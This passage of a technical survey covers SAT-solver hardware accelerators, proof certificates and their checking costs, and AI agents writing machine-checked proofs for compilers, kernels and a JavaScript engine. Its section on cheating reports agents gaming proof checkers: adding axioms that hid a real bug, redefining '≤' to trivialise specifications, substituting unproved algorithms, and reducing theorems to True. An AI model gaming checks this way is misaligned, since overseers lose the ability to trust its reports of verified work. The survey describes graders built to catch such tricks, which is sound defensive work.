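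General designs avoid compilation by loading the clauses into a fixed circuit as data. *A Practical Reconfigurable Hardware Accelerator for Boolean Satisfiability Solvers* (Davis, Tan and colleagues, 2008) describes one that loads a formula in milliseconds and holds tens of thousands of variables and clauses. In simulation, it made propagation 3.7 to 38.6 times faster. By Amdahl's law, this would make a complete solver about 2.4 to 8 times faster, ignoring communication overhead.

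Govindasamy and colleagues built a smaller accelerator that gives every clause its own processor. The chip has room for 224 clauses and 63 variables, so larger formulas have to move in and out in pieces. They report a speedup of up to six times over a plain backtracking program that does not learn clauses. The result depends heavily on the shape of the formula:

| Variables | Clauses | Clauses per variable | Speedup |
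|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 224 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 126 | 448 | 3.6 | 0.21 |
| 630 | 2,240 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| 63 | 22,400 | 356 | 6.3 |
| 630 | 22,400 | 36 | 3.3 |

Formulas from circuits have roughly three clauses per variable. At a similar ratio, the accelerator helps only when the whole formula fits on the chip, and with 630 variables it is ten times slower than the software. The sixfold speedup needs hundreds of clauses per variable, which is very unusual in verification.

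Propagation accelerators leave decisions and clause learning to ordinary software. Lo, Chang and Cong (2025) describe *SAT-Accel* as "a modern SAT solver on a FPGA". A design that also learns clauses on the chip could avoid much of the communication with software, but it would need space for the clauses that accumulate during the search.

### Solving inside memory

Custom chips can remove the wait for memory by computing inside the memory cells. HiM, which Han and colleagues presented at the DATE chip-design conference in 2026, stores a formula as a grid with a row for each variable and a column for each clause. When the circuit applies an assignment to the rows, every column shows within one cycle whether its clause is satisfied.

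HiM also chooses the next decision variable on the chip. By Amdahl's law, this choice becomes the bottleneck once propagation takes only a few cycles. HiM picks the variable that occurs most often in the shortest unsatisfied clauses. Computing this on a CPU takes over 500,000 cycles per decision, which explains why HiM is 306 times faster than a hybrid design that leaves the choice to a CPU. A sensible hybrid would instead use Chaff's conflict-based scores, which take only about 3,200 cycles and which Han and colleagues estimate would add about a 2.8-fold overhead.

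The headline comparison is with MiniSat, and HiM was 26.7 times faster on average. The formulas had between 20 and 125 variables, and the advantage shrank as they grew:

| Formulas | MiniSat | HiM | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 variables, satisfiable | 0.45 ms | 0.002 ms | 233 |
| 50 variables, unsatisfiable | 0.82 ms | 0.028 ms | 29 |
| 75 variables, unsatisfiable | 1.7 ms | 0.11 ms | 16 |
| 100 variables, unsatisfiable | 4.1 ms | 0.37 ms | 11 |
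| 125 variables, unsatisfiable | 10.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 8.7 |

On the smallest formulas, MiniSat probably spends most of its time starting up. On the larger ones, it benefits from clause learning, which HiM lacks. If HiM's speedup kept falling at the rate of the last two rows, it would disappear at around 340 variables. This extrapolation is crude because the decline was slowing, but these formulas are still thousands of times smaller than those from CBMC. The HiM times also come from circuit simulations rather than a manufactured chip.

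The size of the grid is a harder limit, because the grid needs a cell for every pair of variable and clause, even though a typical clause contains only two or three variables. At 1.64 square micrometres per cell, a formula with a million variables and three million clauses would need about five square metres of silicon, or roughly 70 full wafers. Swapping pieces of the formula in and out would save space but bring back the memory traffic that the design is meant to avoid.

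*Accelerating Hybrid XOR-CNF Boolean Satisfiability Problems Natively with In-Memory Computing* (Im, Böhm and colleagues, 2026) uses memristors, which store a value as an electrical resistance. Currents along each wire add up, giving the number of true literals in a clause, which TurboSAT computes by matrix multiplication. The design also handles parity constraints directly. Writing a parity constraint on ten variables as clauses takes 512 of them, unless the encoding adds new variables.

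In simulations on cryptographic problems with up to 300 variables and 1,016 clauses, the accelerator was about ten times faster than leading CPU solvers and used about a thousandth of the energy. It uses local search, so it cannot prove that a problem has no solution.

### Which gains apply to proofs

The headline figures measure such different things that ranking them by size would be misleading:

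| Design | Reported speedup | Compared with | Largest formulas | Can prove "unsatisfiable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaFROST (GPU) | 1.3 | Same solver without GPU | 13 million variables | Yes |
| GaloisSAT (GPU and 128 threads) | 1.29 in PAR-2 | Kissat, one thread | Over 100 million clauses | Yes |
| GPAP-S (GPU) | 83–1,571 | CMSGen, one core | 1.1 million clauses | No |
| FPGA with 224 clause processors | Up to 6.3 | Plain backtracking | 22,400 clauses | Yes |
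| HiM (simulated chip) | 26.7 | MiniSat | 125 variables | Yes |
| Memristor chip (mostly simulated) | About 10 | CPU solvers | 300 variables | No |

The two designs that can complete proofs and were tested on large formulas have the smallest reported gains. Small custom chips might still be useful where energy is scarce and the same kind of tiny formula arises millions of times, but software already solves such formulas in milliseconds.

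AI servers can also help with verification through their CPUs. The machine that Dai and colleagues used for TurboSAT has 144 CPU cores and four GPUs. MallobSat, the clause-sharing solver from the previous section, needs no GPU, so a company could run it on the CPU cores of its AI servers while the GPUs run the models that write the code.

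## Proof certificates and the cost of checking them

The fastest solvers are also the most complicated. They run thousands of threads that exchange clauses, and some contain code written by AI agents. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by substituting its values into the clauses, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no assignment to check. The answer looks the same whether the solver completed its search or a bug made it skip part of it. In verification, a wrong "unsatisfiable" is the dangerous error because that answer clears code for release.

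Such bugs are common in new tools. The 2024 Hardware Model Checking Competition was the first to require certificates, and the organisers tested the entrants beforehand on automatically generated circuits. Froleyks and colleagues report that at first every model checker produced invalid certificates. After many fixes, 44 of the 1,536 certificates in the competition itself were still wrong, and eight of these were supposed counterexamples for circuits that other tools had proved safe. Checking certificates catches such errors whether a person or an AI agent wrote the solver.

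### A proof in three lines

The seven clauses from the section on SAT solvers have a short certificate:

```
1.  ¬c ∨ d               5.  c ∨ ¬f
2.  ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ e          6.  a ∨ e
3.  ¬d ∨ ¬e              7.  a ∨ b
4.  c ∨ d ∨ f

 8.  ¬a ∨ ¬d             using 2, 3
 9.  d                   using 1, 5, 4
10.  the empty clause    using 9, 8, 3, 6
```

To check a line, the checker assumes the new clause is false and goes through the listed clauses in order. Each clause before the last must force the value of a variable, and the last must be false under the values set so far.

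- **Line 8.** Assume that a and d are both true. Clause 2 forces e to be true, and clause 3 fails.
- **Line 9.** Assume that d is false. Clause 1 makes c false, clause 5 makes f false, and clause 4 fails.
- **Line 10.** The empty clause is always false, so there is nothing to assume. Clause 9 makes d true, clause 8 makes a false, clause 3 makes e false, and clause 6 fails.

This kind of step, called reverse unit propagation, makes proofs more compact than listing each resolution separately (*Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver*, 2021). Here three lines replace six resolution steps.

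The certificate above is essentially in the LRAT format. The older DRAT format leaves out the "using" column, so the checker has to find the relevant clauses by propagating through the whole formula. Suppose line 8 were "¬d, using 2, 3". An LRAT checker would reject it, because clause 2 forces nothing when only d is known. A DRAT checker would accept it, because clauses 3, 6 and 2, in that order, justify it. DRAT is easier for solver developers to support, but checking it repeats much of the solver's most time-consuming work. Both formats also let the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves memory and cannot create a contradiction.

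Some useful steps add clauses that do not follow from the formula. One example is bounded variable addition, the technique behind the 2023 competition winner. The example in the section on solver progress used a different formula, made up of (a ∨ d), (a ∨ e) and four similar clauses. The solver introduces a new variable x and first adds (x ∨ d) and (x ∨ e). Setting x to true satisfies both, so adding them is harmless. The solver then adds (¬x ∨ a). To check this step, the checker resolves the new clause with every clause that contains x, which gives (a ∨ d) and (a ∨ e). Both are already in the original formula, so any assignment that satisfies the old formula can be extended to satisfy the new one. This rule is the "RAT" in both names (resolution asymmetric tautology). Parallel solvers mostly cannot certify such steps yet, so a team that wants certificates from them may have to give up some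 of the techniques that winning solvers use.

### Checkers that are themselves verified

An LRAT checker is simple enough that researchers can prove it correct. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) describes checkers with a machine-checked guarantee that if they accept a proof, the formula is unsatisfiable. The paper also describes how to split very large proofs into parts that a checker can verify separately, as long as it also confirms that the formula at the end of each part implies the formula at the start of the next. One of the paper's checkers, verified in Coq (now called Rocq), took 8 minutes and 25 seconds to confirm the last unverified SAT step in the Pythagorean triples proof.

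Mistakes can still occur outside the verified checker. *Scalable Proof Producing Multi-Threaded SAT Solving with Gimsatul* (2022) gives the example of cake_lpr, a verified checker that can process the parts of a cube-and-conquer proof in parallel. The final check takes the unsatisfiability of each part from command-line arguments, which anyone could forge. A more ordinary source of mistakes is the translation from code to clauses. If a bounded model checker encodes a program wrongly, the certificate is still a valid proof, but it applies to the wrong formula.

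SMT solvers, which most program verifiers depend on, are further behind than SAT solvers in certifying their results. The SAT Competition has required certificates for almost a decade and disqualifies a solver from its main track for a single invalid certificate. The SMT competition has not yet adopted a common certificate standard because it covers so many theories, according to Froleyks and colleagues.

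### Two terabytes in four minutes

In *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026) measured proof sizes on the 2025 SAT Competition problems. CaDiCaL had 5,000 seconds per problem, and the parallel solver MallobSat had 300.

| Solver and certificate | Cores | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, one file | 1 | 0.5 GiB | 14 GiB |
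| MallobSat, one combined file | 768 | 1.2 GiB | 130 GiB |
| MallobSat, one file per thread | 48 | 3.4 GiB | 54 GiB |
| MallobSat, one file per thread | 768 | 33 GiB | 797 GiB |
| MallobSat, one file per thread | 3,072 | 128 GiB | 2,011 GiB |

The largest proof concerns a graph-colouring formula with only 273 variables. Proofs of famous mathematical results have taken up even more space. The Pythagorean triples proof took up nearly 200 terabytes, and Heule's 2018 proof about Schur numbers, another colouring problem, took up two petabytes.

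For sequential solvers, checking is rarely the obstacle. CaDiCaL writes about 2 MiB of proof per second, and the LRAT check always finished within a few minutes, even after runs of over an hour. At that rate, the 1.5 million one-second obligations in the first section's cost model would produce about 3 TiB of certificates a day. Storing that much is affordable, especially if the company deletes each certificate after checking it.

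Parallel solving makes proofs harder to check. Five minutes on 3,072 cores is 256 core-hours of reasoning, and a single checker working at the speed of one solver thread would need almost 11 days to repeat it all. The threads' proofs also depend on one another, because every thread uses clauses that others have learned.

One solution is to trace the proof backwards from the empty clause, discard the unused steps, and combine the rest into one file. In earlier experiments on 1,520 cores, assembling the file took about as long as solving, and assembling and checking it took about twice as long as solving. Some checks ran out of time, and one ran out of memory, since a single machine had to hold clauses previously spread over many machines.

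PalRUP, the format that Götz and colleagues propose, keeps one file per thread and checks all the files in parallel:

1. Each checker goes through its own file. When the thread imported a clause from another thread, the checker accepts the clause provisionally and records it.
2. The checkers send these records to the threads that claim to have derived the clauses.
3. Each receiving checker confirms that its file contains exactly those clauses.

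If two threads could cite each other's clauses in a circle, they could prove anything. PalRUP prevents this by numbering all clauses and requiring each clause to have a higher number than the clauses it depends on. A clause's number also identifies the thread that produced it. With four threads, clause 4,714 must come from thread 2, because 4,714 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4.

When writing these files, MallobSat solved 317 problems instead of 318 on 768 cores, and 274 instead of 284 on 48 cores. For runs longer than a minute, checking added on average 11% to the solving time on 48 cores, 29% on 768 and 48% on 3,072. The share grows because more threads exchange more clauses. The two-terabyte proof took 258 seconds to produce and 127 seconds to check. The checker is not yet formally verified, but its three small sequential programs are designed to make that possible.

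### Checking while the solver runs

Mallob can also check its reasoning during the search, without storing a proof. Every solver thread has its own checker, which verifies each clause the thread learns and issues a fingerprint, a 128-bit code that only the checkers can compute. When another thread imports the clause, that thread's checker uses the fingerprint to confirm that the clause has already been approved. *Trusted Scalable SAT Solving with On-The-Fly LRAT Checking* introduced the method for single formulas.

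*Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving* (Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to series of related queries. A clause learned after the formula has grown may not hold for the earlier version, so each fingerprint covers the version of the formula as well as the clause.

Mallob solved 330 competition problems with checking and 339 without, using 1,216 cores and a limit of five minutes per problem. Checking slowed it by 25% on average. The loss was larger in bounded model checking, where the number of problems solved on a 76-core machine fell from 409 to 362, though sequential CaDiCaL with checking solved only 285. These problems required an average of 2,619 solver calls each, almost all trivial, and every result had to wait for a checker to confirm it.

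The checkers also need their own copies of the clauses, which raised memory use by 45%, or 32% with compression. Götz and colleagues estimate that PalRUP adds two to three times as much time as real-time checking does on hard problems at large scale. But PalRUP leaves a proof that a customer or regulator can check again later, whereas with real-time checking they have to trust that the run took place as described. Real-time checking may be enough for a company that reruns its proofs after every code change.

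### When checking takes longer than finding

A model checker's certificate has to cover an unlimited number of steps. For a simple system, an inductive invariant is enough, such as x < 6 for the three-bit counter in the section on bounded model checking. In the hardware competition, the certificate is a witness circuit, which is a circuit with its own invariant. Two SAT formulas establish that the invariant holds in the witness circuit, and three more establish that the original circuit is therefore safe.

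For rIC3, the winner in 2024, checking all certificates and counterexamples added 34% to the total running time. The overhead for the other entrants ranged from 2% to 66%. Witness circuits had 1.74 times as many gates as the originals (geometric mean). When rIC3 had to both find and validate each answer within an hour, it solved only one fewer problem on each of two benchmark sets and still beat ABC, the previous champion, which produced no certificates.

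A few certificates were far harder to check than to find. *Challenging Certificates from Model Checking*, by Froleyks, Yu and Biere, lists 20 validation formulas that they submitted to the SAT Competition as difficult benchmarks. MiniSat failed to solve 11 of them within 10 hours. rIC3 had solved most of the corresponding model-checking problems in under 20 seconds, and one in 0.64 seconds. The modern solver Kissat validated all 1,492 correct certificates from the competition within 10 hours each, so part of the difficulty was MiniSat's age.

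The rest probably comes from information that the certificate leaves out. Nine of the 11 formulas test whether each step of the original circuit corresponds to a valid step of the witness circuit. A model checker that simplifies a circuit has information about which gates it merged and why, but the validator receives only two different circuits and has to reconstruct the connection. rIC3 also establishes an invariant through thousands of small queries, while the validator receives the whole problem as one formula. For five of the six slowest certificates in the competition, another tool's witness circuit for the same problem took less than 100 seconds to check. A longer or better-organised certificate can therefore save far more time than it adds, as the hints in LRAT do.

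### Lean's kernel and 13 million lines

Proof assistants divide the work in a similar way. In Lean, automated tactics search for a proof and produce a detailed proof term, and the kernel checks that the term proves the stated theorem. Lean can compile separate files in parallel, but it must compile a file's imports first, and the kernel normally checks the theorems within a file in order. The longest chain of imports therefore sets a minimum build time, however many cores are available. Projects that use Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, usually download it already compiled to avoid the wait.

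The largest Lean proof so far is Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI agents wrote in 11 days in August 2026. It has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory. The build uses up to 563 core-hours, and its running time is about 2% of the 11 days the agents spent writing the proof.

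During the project, the agents avoided these long builds by compiling each proof against only the statements of the theorems it used. Thousands of agents' proofs could then be checked independently, but a theorem marked "proved" might still depend on an error in the results behind it. Afterwards, the team recompiled everything outside the platform and checked that no theorem was used, directly or indirectly, in its own proof, which is the same circularity that PalRUP's numbering prevents. The team also confirmed that the result relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

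Upgrading Lean from version 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, also took a lot of work because 5,672 of the proof files, or 19%, needed individual repairs. The theorems were still true, but many proof scripts depended on the exact behaviour of Lean's automation.

The kernel is small, but it can still have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). That bug worked only if the malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator, a tool that replays the finished proof separately and compares its statement with a trusted reference file.

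The other bug also got past comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that one proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda, which has since been fixed. A second kernel is still a strong defence against accidental errors, but it is weaker against an AI system that keeps searching for anything the checkers will accept. Anthropic's Fermat proof passed both comparator and nanoda.

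### What the Lean code settles in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel checks every step, including those a tired referee would skip, so it rejects any step that a sign error makes invalid.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, explains that readers still have to check such papers, first by comparing the theorem in the code with the one in the paper. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything.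 For these papers, Lean's kernel checks only the part written in Lean, and a referee must check the rest. The broader problem of whether a formal statement captures the intended meaning also affects software specifications.

Readers also have to compile the code, preferably in a sandbox because Lean files can run arbitrary commands. Compiling a short proof takes little effort. But when the blog's author tried to compile the Fermat proof at Anthropic's request, the computer ran out of memory, and the check had to wait until Anthropic lent a 96-core machine.

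## AI models that write proofs about code

A computer can check a finished proof in seconds or hours, but writing one can take years of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code researchers proved correct against a formal specification in 2009. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. Because seL4 is a microkernel, complex parts of the operating system, such as memory management, run outside it and are unverified, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026).

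The proof took about 20 person-years, nine times as much work as the roughly 2.2 spent designing and writing the kernel. About nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the developers expected the proof of a similar kernel to take six.

Proof effort also grows faster than the size of the problem. In a 2015 study of lemmas from seL4 and other Isabelle projects, Matichuk and colleagues found that the length of a proof rises roughly with the square of the length of its statement, counting all the definitions the statement relies on. A statement twice as long therefore needs a proof about four times as long, while two separate statements of the original length need only about twice as much proof in total.

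### The generate-and-check loop

AI models can now do much of this writing by trial and error. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, used a simple version of the method. ("Vericoding" is their word for generating code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification.)

1. The model receives a specification with blanks for the code, the invariants and the proof.
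2. It fills in the blanks.
3. A script looks for known ways of bypassing the checker, such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof.
4. Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the file.
5. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in total.

Newer agents run this loop for hours and decide when to call the checker, look up a lemma or start again. Other systems check every step. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes such a system for seL4, in which a fine-tuned model proposes a single proof step and Isabelle runs it. Other tools repair faulty steps and discard any that lead to a statement with a counterexample.

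### Repairing a loop invariant

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, give the example of a program that sorts the values at even positions of a list in one direction and those at odd positions in the other. It first splits the list in two:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    if i is even:  append a[i] to evens
    else:          append a[i] to odds
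    i = i + 1
```

A later loop reads (n + 1)/2 entries from `evens` and n/2 from `odds`, both rounded down. The proof has to show that these entries exist, and an agent might prove this as follows.

The first attempt at an invariant is `len(evens) + len(odds) = i`. Every iteration preserves this, since it adds one entry and increases i by one. But for n = 5, the invariant would allow five entries in one list and none in the other, so the checker cannot prove `len(evens) = (n + 1)/2`.

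The second attempt is `len(evens) = (i + 1)/2` and `len(odds) = i/2`, which is also true before every iteration. At i = 4, both lists have two entries. The next iteration adds a[4] to `evens`, giving three and two, as the formulas require for i = 5. But when the loop ends, all the checker can establish about i is that i ≥ n, so it cannot prove that i = n.

The third attempt adds `i ≤ n` to the same two equations. The loop body runs only when `i < n`, so adding one to `i` never takes it past `n`. When the loop ends, `i ≤ n` and "not `i < n`" together give `i = n`, and the proof succeeds.

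The failed attempts are invented, but the final invariant is from a proof by EasyProver, Ganguly and colleagues' proving system. EasyProver's complete proof for the 67-line Rust program, which has six loops, is 336 lines long. It shows that the program always finishes without an error and returns a list of the right length, but not that the values are sorted.

### How a model's insight changes the scaling

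Once the AI model has supplied the right invariant, the work no longer grows with the number of iterations, unlike in bounded model checking. Only a few small proof obligations remain, and they can be checked in parallel.

Finding the invariant is now the hard part, and nobody has a formula for how much computing that takes. A model trained on thousands of similar loops may produce the invariant immediately, even where a solver would have had to explore a trillion states, but it may never find one for an unfamiliar system.

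Larger proofs also need lemmas, and EasyProver divides the search for them among multiple agents. A parent agent starts child agents to try different strategies or prove separate lemmas, and the children can start children of their own. A child may call its tools dozens of times but return only the finished lemma, so its failed attempts don't fill the parent's limited context. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. A pool of Lean servers checked their attempts, taking about 0.2 seconds for each once the libraries were loaded. The approach works only if the parent chooses lemmas that fit together.

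### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and tested ordinary language models on those that passed their quality checks. The models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. They had to write more of the proof themselves in Lean than in Dafny and Verus, which use automated solvers. The tasks also differed between languages, so the language was not the only reason for the gap.

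Those scores are now out of date. The best initial score on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks that the vericoding benchmark partly reused, was 4.9% in 2025. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 verification conditions from industrial software, specialised provers reached at most 3.0% in early 2026. By October, EasyProver had settled all 189 VERINA tasks and 597 of the NTP4VC conditions, using Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training. It settled nine of the 597 by refuting them, because those conditions were false. Both sets of tasks supply the code, whereas vericoding requires the model to write it.

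Ganguly and colleagues therefore built a harder test, AEGIS. An agent writes Rust programs for competitive programming problems, and the tool Aeneas translates them into Lean, including every possible overflow and out-of-range access. A second agent writes properties for EasyProver to prove. With 30 minutes per property, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000. It succeeded on 84% of properties about edge cases but only 31% of explicit contracts. It failed, for example, to prove that a 66-line merge sort always finishes without an error. The program has eight loops whose positions depend on one another.

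Whole repositories are harder still to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated parts of 43 real projects into Lean and gave agents 90 minutes per repository to write a total of 743 functions and prove 2,705 specifications. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. For example, it proved all 48 specifications for a version of python-ecdsa, a digital-signature library. Claude Opus 4.8 was second, completing eight repositories. Both models date from mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

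On a smart contract called piggybank, every agent proved the same 17 specifications, which each describe a single call to the contract, and failed on the same six. Those six describe every state the blockchain can reach, so proving them requires an invariant that holds across all calls.

Ye and colleagues also measured how long a chain of dependent lemmas each specification needed in one agent's finished proofs, then checked how the other runs did on the same specifications. When the agents wrote both code and proofs, they proved 84% of the specifications that needed no extra lemma and 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more. Depth still limits what machines can prove, but the difficulty now comes from long chains of lemmas rather than long executions.

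Agents that write their own code can sometimes avoid a difficult proof. In five runs, they replaced a complicated reference algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and proved all 250 specifications, which required correct answers but not speed. When they had to work with the reference code, they proved 201.

### Compilers, a kernel and a JavaScript engine

The zlib proof from the first section is an early example from a real project. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, describes it in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* Kim Morrison, an engineer on the Lean team, had Claude convert the compression library from C to Lean with minimal guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, ran the library's existing tests on it, and then proved the theorem. A faster version, with a proof that it behaves identically, was still under way. The theorem's one-gigabyte limit is a by-product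 of how Claude built the proof, and de Moura expects a human engineer would have removed it. The proof covers the new Lean code, not the widely used C library.

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Code prove one pass of the CertiCoq compiler correct. The 7,800-line proof took about 96 hours, while human experts had spent several months on a closely related pass. Claude had their proof as a template, so the comparison overstates its speed advantage.

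*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ported the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program allows. Its first version took about three person-years. One expert directed AI agents in the port, which took six weeks, and only three of the 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction. When automatic proving stopped, 471 of the 4,908 proof obligations were still unproved, and the expert had to guide agents through them file by file.

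The port also made the compiler easier for an agent to improve. In 24 active hours, GPT-6-astra produced a Lean version whose compiled programs ran 11.7% faster than the original's, compared with 2.3% for a Rocq version. Both versions kept the correctness theorem. This was a single trial in each language.

The most ambitious project is a proof of xv6, a teaching operating system with processes, a file system and support for several cores. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6's compiled machine code, so the proof doesn't depend on the C compiler being correct. The main theorem covers what appears on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The work uncovered 11 bugs, including one that made the search program `grep` stop silently at any line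 of 1,023 bytes or more.

The agents wrote the proofs, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to supply many of the ideas. For example, the agents first described the file system in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks and could not handle the detail. They finished only after the researchers made them define files, directories and a file tree. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal, and the researchers discarded the work and restarted with more precise instructions.

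In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) needed to intervene much less to verify a small JavaScript engine with an AI agent. The engine contains a just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code while a program runs and is a frequent target of browser attacks. The theorem guarantees that no JavaScript program can crash the engine, but not that the engine produces correct results. Ebner sent 182 messages, 68 of which were variations on "please continue". The most important message came on the fifth day, when Ebner noticed that the agent was not using separation logic, a method that lets each part of a proof consider only the memory it uses. The agent then had to convert about 28,000 lines to use it.

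| Project | System | Proof | Time | Model output | Human messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines of Rocq | 102 days | 235 million tokens | 6,058 |
| SafeJIT | 6,476 lines of C | 485,000 lines of Lean | 4 weeks | 71 million tokens | 182 |
| CompCert4Lean | C compiler | 392,000 lines of Lean, including the compiler | 6 weeks | 288 million tokens | 1,071 |

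The xv6 proof has 240 lines of Rocq for every line of code, ten times seL4's ratio, partly because it covers machine code, several cores and some user programs. But it took two researchers 102 days, which is at most 204 person-days, or less than one person-year. That is about a sixteenth of seL4's human effort per line of code, although the theorems differ too much for an exact comparison.

The length of a proof matters less when nobody has to write or read it, but a machine still has to check it. A full build of the xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on 24 cores. An AI agent later ported the proof to Lean, where it is half as long and compiles five times as fast.

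*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that one person with consumer AI subscriptions went from application code through a verified compiler to a processor design in five weeks, with no human reviewing any of the proofs.

### Cheating and empty theorems

An agent may satisfy a proof checker without proving anything useful. When one of the xv6 agents could not verify a file-system function, it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which hid a real bug that the agent had not detected. Rocq can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so an added axiom is easy to find if someone looks.

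Vero's automatic grader copies only the parts an agent was allowed to edit into a clean repository, which undoes any change to the specifications. It then rejects proofs that rely on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This second check rejected 368 results, most of which used `native_decide`, a command that checks a claim by running compiled code instead of having Lean's kernel check each step. Many of these claims are true, but accepting the proofs requires trusting the whole Lean compiler.

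An agent can also cheat without adding an axiom. For example, it can redefine "≤" for floating-point numbers so that the comparison is always true, which makes every specification that uses it trivial. Vero's grader flags suspicious definitions and has a language model judge the unclear ones.

In the cleverest case, the agent had to write a function that returns the length of the shortest route through a network and prove that no route is shorter. For the proof, it defined the function as "whichever number satisfies the specification", which left almost nothing to prove. It then used a Lean feature to run a real algorithm in the function's place. That algorithm gave the right answer on all 20,440 test networks, but the proof did not cover it. Testing could not have exposed the trick, and the grader now bans the feature from submitted code.

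A theorem can also lose its content without any obvious intent to cheat. In the CompCert port, agents reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which Lean accepts. Other agents found them by comparing each statement with the Rocq original, before any proofs depended on them. Reviewing and repairing the translation used about 59% of the project's tokens. In the xv6 project, a theorem about surviving power failures was worthless for a while because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

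EasyProver avoids some of these problems by freezing the statement after one agent writes it and having a different agent prove it. A person still has to judge whether the frozen statement is the right one. For xv6, this means reading about 4,600 lines of definitions behind the main theorem, besides the official processor model. That is far less than the 1.6 million lines of proof, but still about 70% as long as the kernel.

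### What the proof adds to the cost

Few projects report separately how much work went into the code and the proof, though SafeJIT comes closest. An agent wrote the first engine in under two hours, while the first proved version took about ten eight-hour working days, or 40 times as long. The two main verification sessions produced 67 million of the project's 71 million output tokens. Those sessions include some later work on the engine, but the remaining 4 million tokens cover the entire first engine, plus reviews and tools.

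For seL4, the proof took only nine times as much work as the code. AI seems to have greatly reduced the work for both, but more so for code, leaving proof as a larger share of the total. SafeJIT is a single project, so this is weak evidence, especially since its proof goes down to machine code and seL4's original proof stopped at C.

In Vero, the best agent cost $2,865 to run on all 43 repositories when it wrote both code and proofs, or about $67 per repository and $1.21 for each specification it proved. It cost $2,964 when it received the code and wrote only proofs. Writing the code hardly affected the cost because the agent's median run had 65 lines of code and over 1,000 lines of proof.

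Costs per line are harder to compare. Anthropic's unverified C compiler, mentioned in the first section, cost just under 20 cents a line. Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent under $3,000 on AI subscriptions, or about 45 cents per line of xv6, for the proof alone. But the subscriptions were flat-rate, so their price doesn't reflect how much computing the agents used. Even at ten cents per million tokens, the 174 billion tokens the agents read would have cost over $17,000, or $2.60 a line.

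Accepting a weaker guarantee can shorten development. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) compares two ways for agents to add optimisations to a compiler. In the first, the agent proves once that the optimisation is always correct. In the second, called credible compilation, the compiler produces a proof for each program it translates, and a checker examines that proof. The first approach took significantly longer to develop because of the proofs. Credible compilation repeats the checking with every compilation and can fail on a particular program, but it never lets a wrong translation through.

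### Will verification become mainstream?

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He argued that most companies avoid it because bugs cost them less than proofs would, partly since users bear much of the damage. AI makes proofs cheaper, and more useful because they can replace human review of generated code. Proof writing also suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Kleppmann expected the main obstacles to become writing specifications and changing engineers' habits.

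De Moura makes a similar case and adds that the checker should come from someone other than the AI vendor and should show a model which goals remain after each step, not just whether the proof passed. He suggests writing a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having the AI prove that a fast one gives the same results. Companies could then assemble verified parts, such as cryptography, storage engines and compilers, into larger systems without repeating the proofs.

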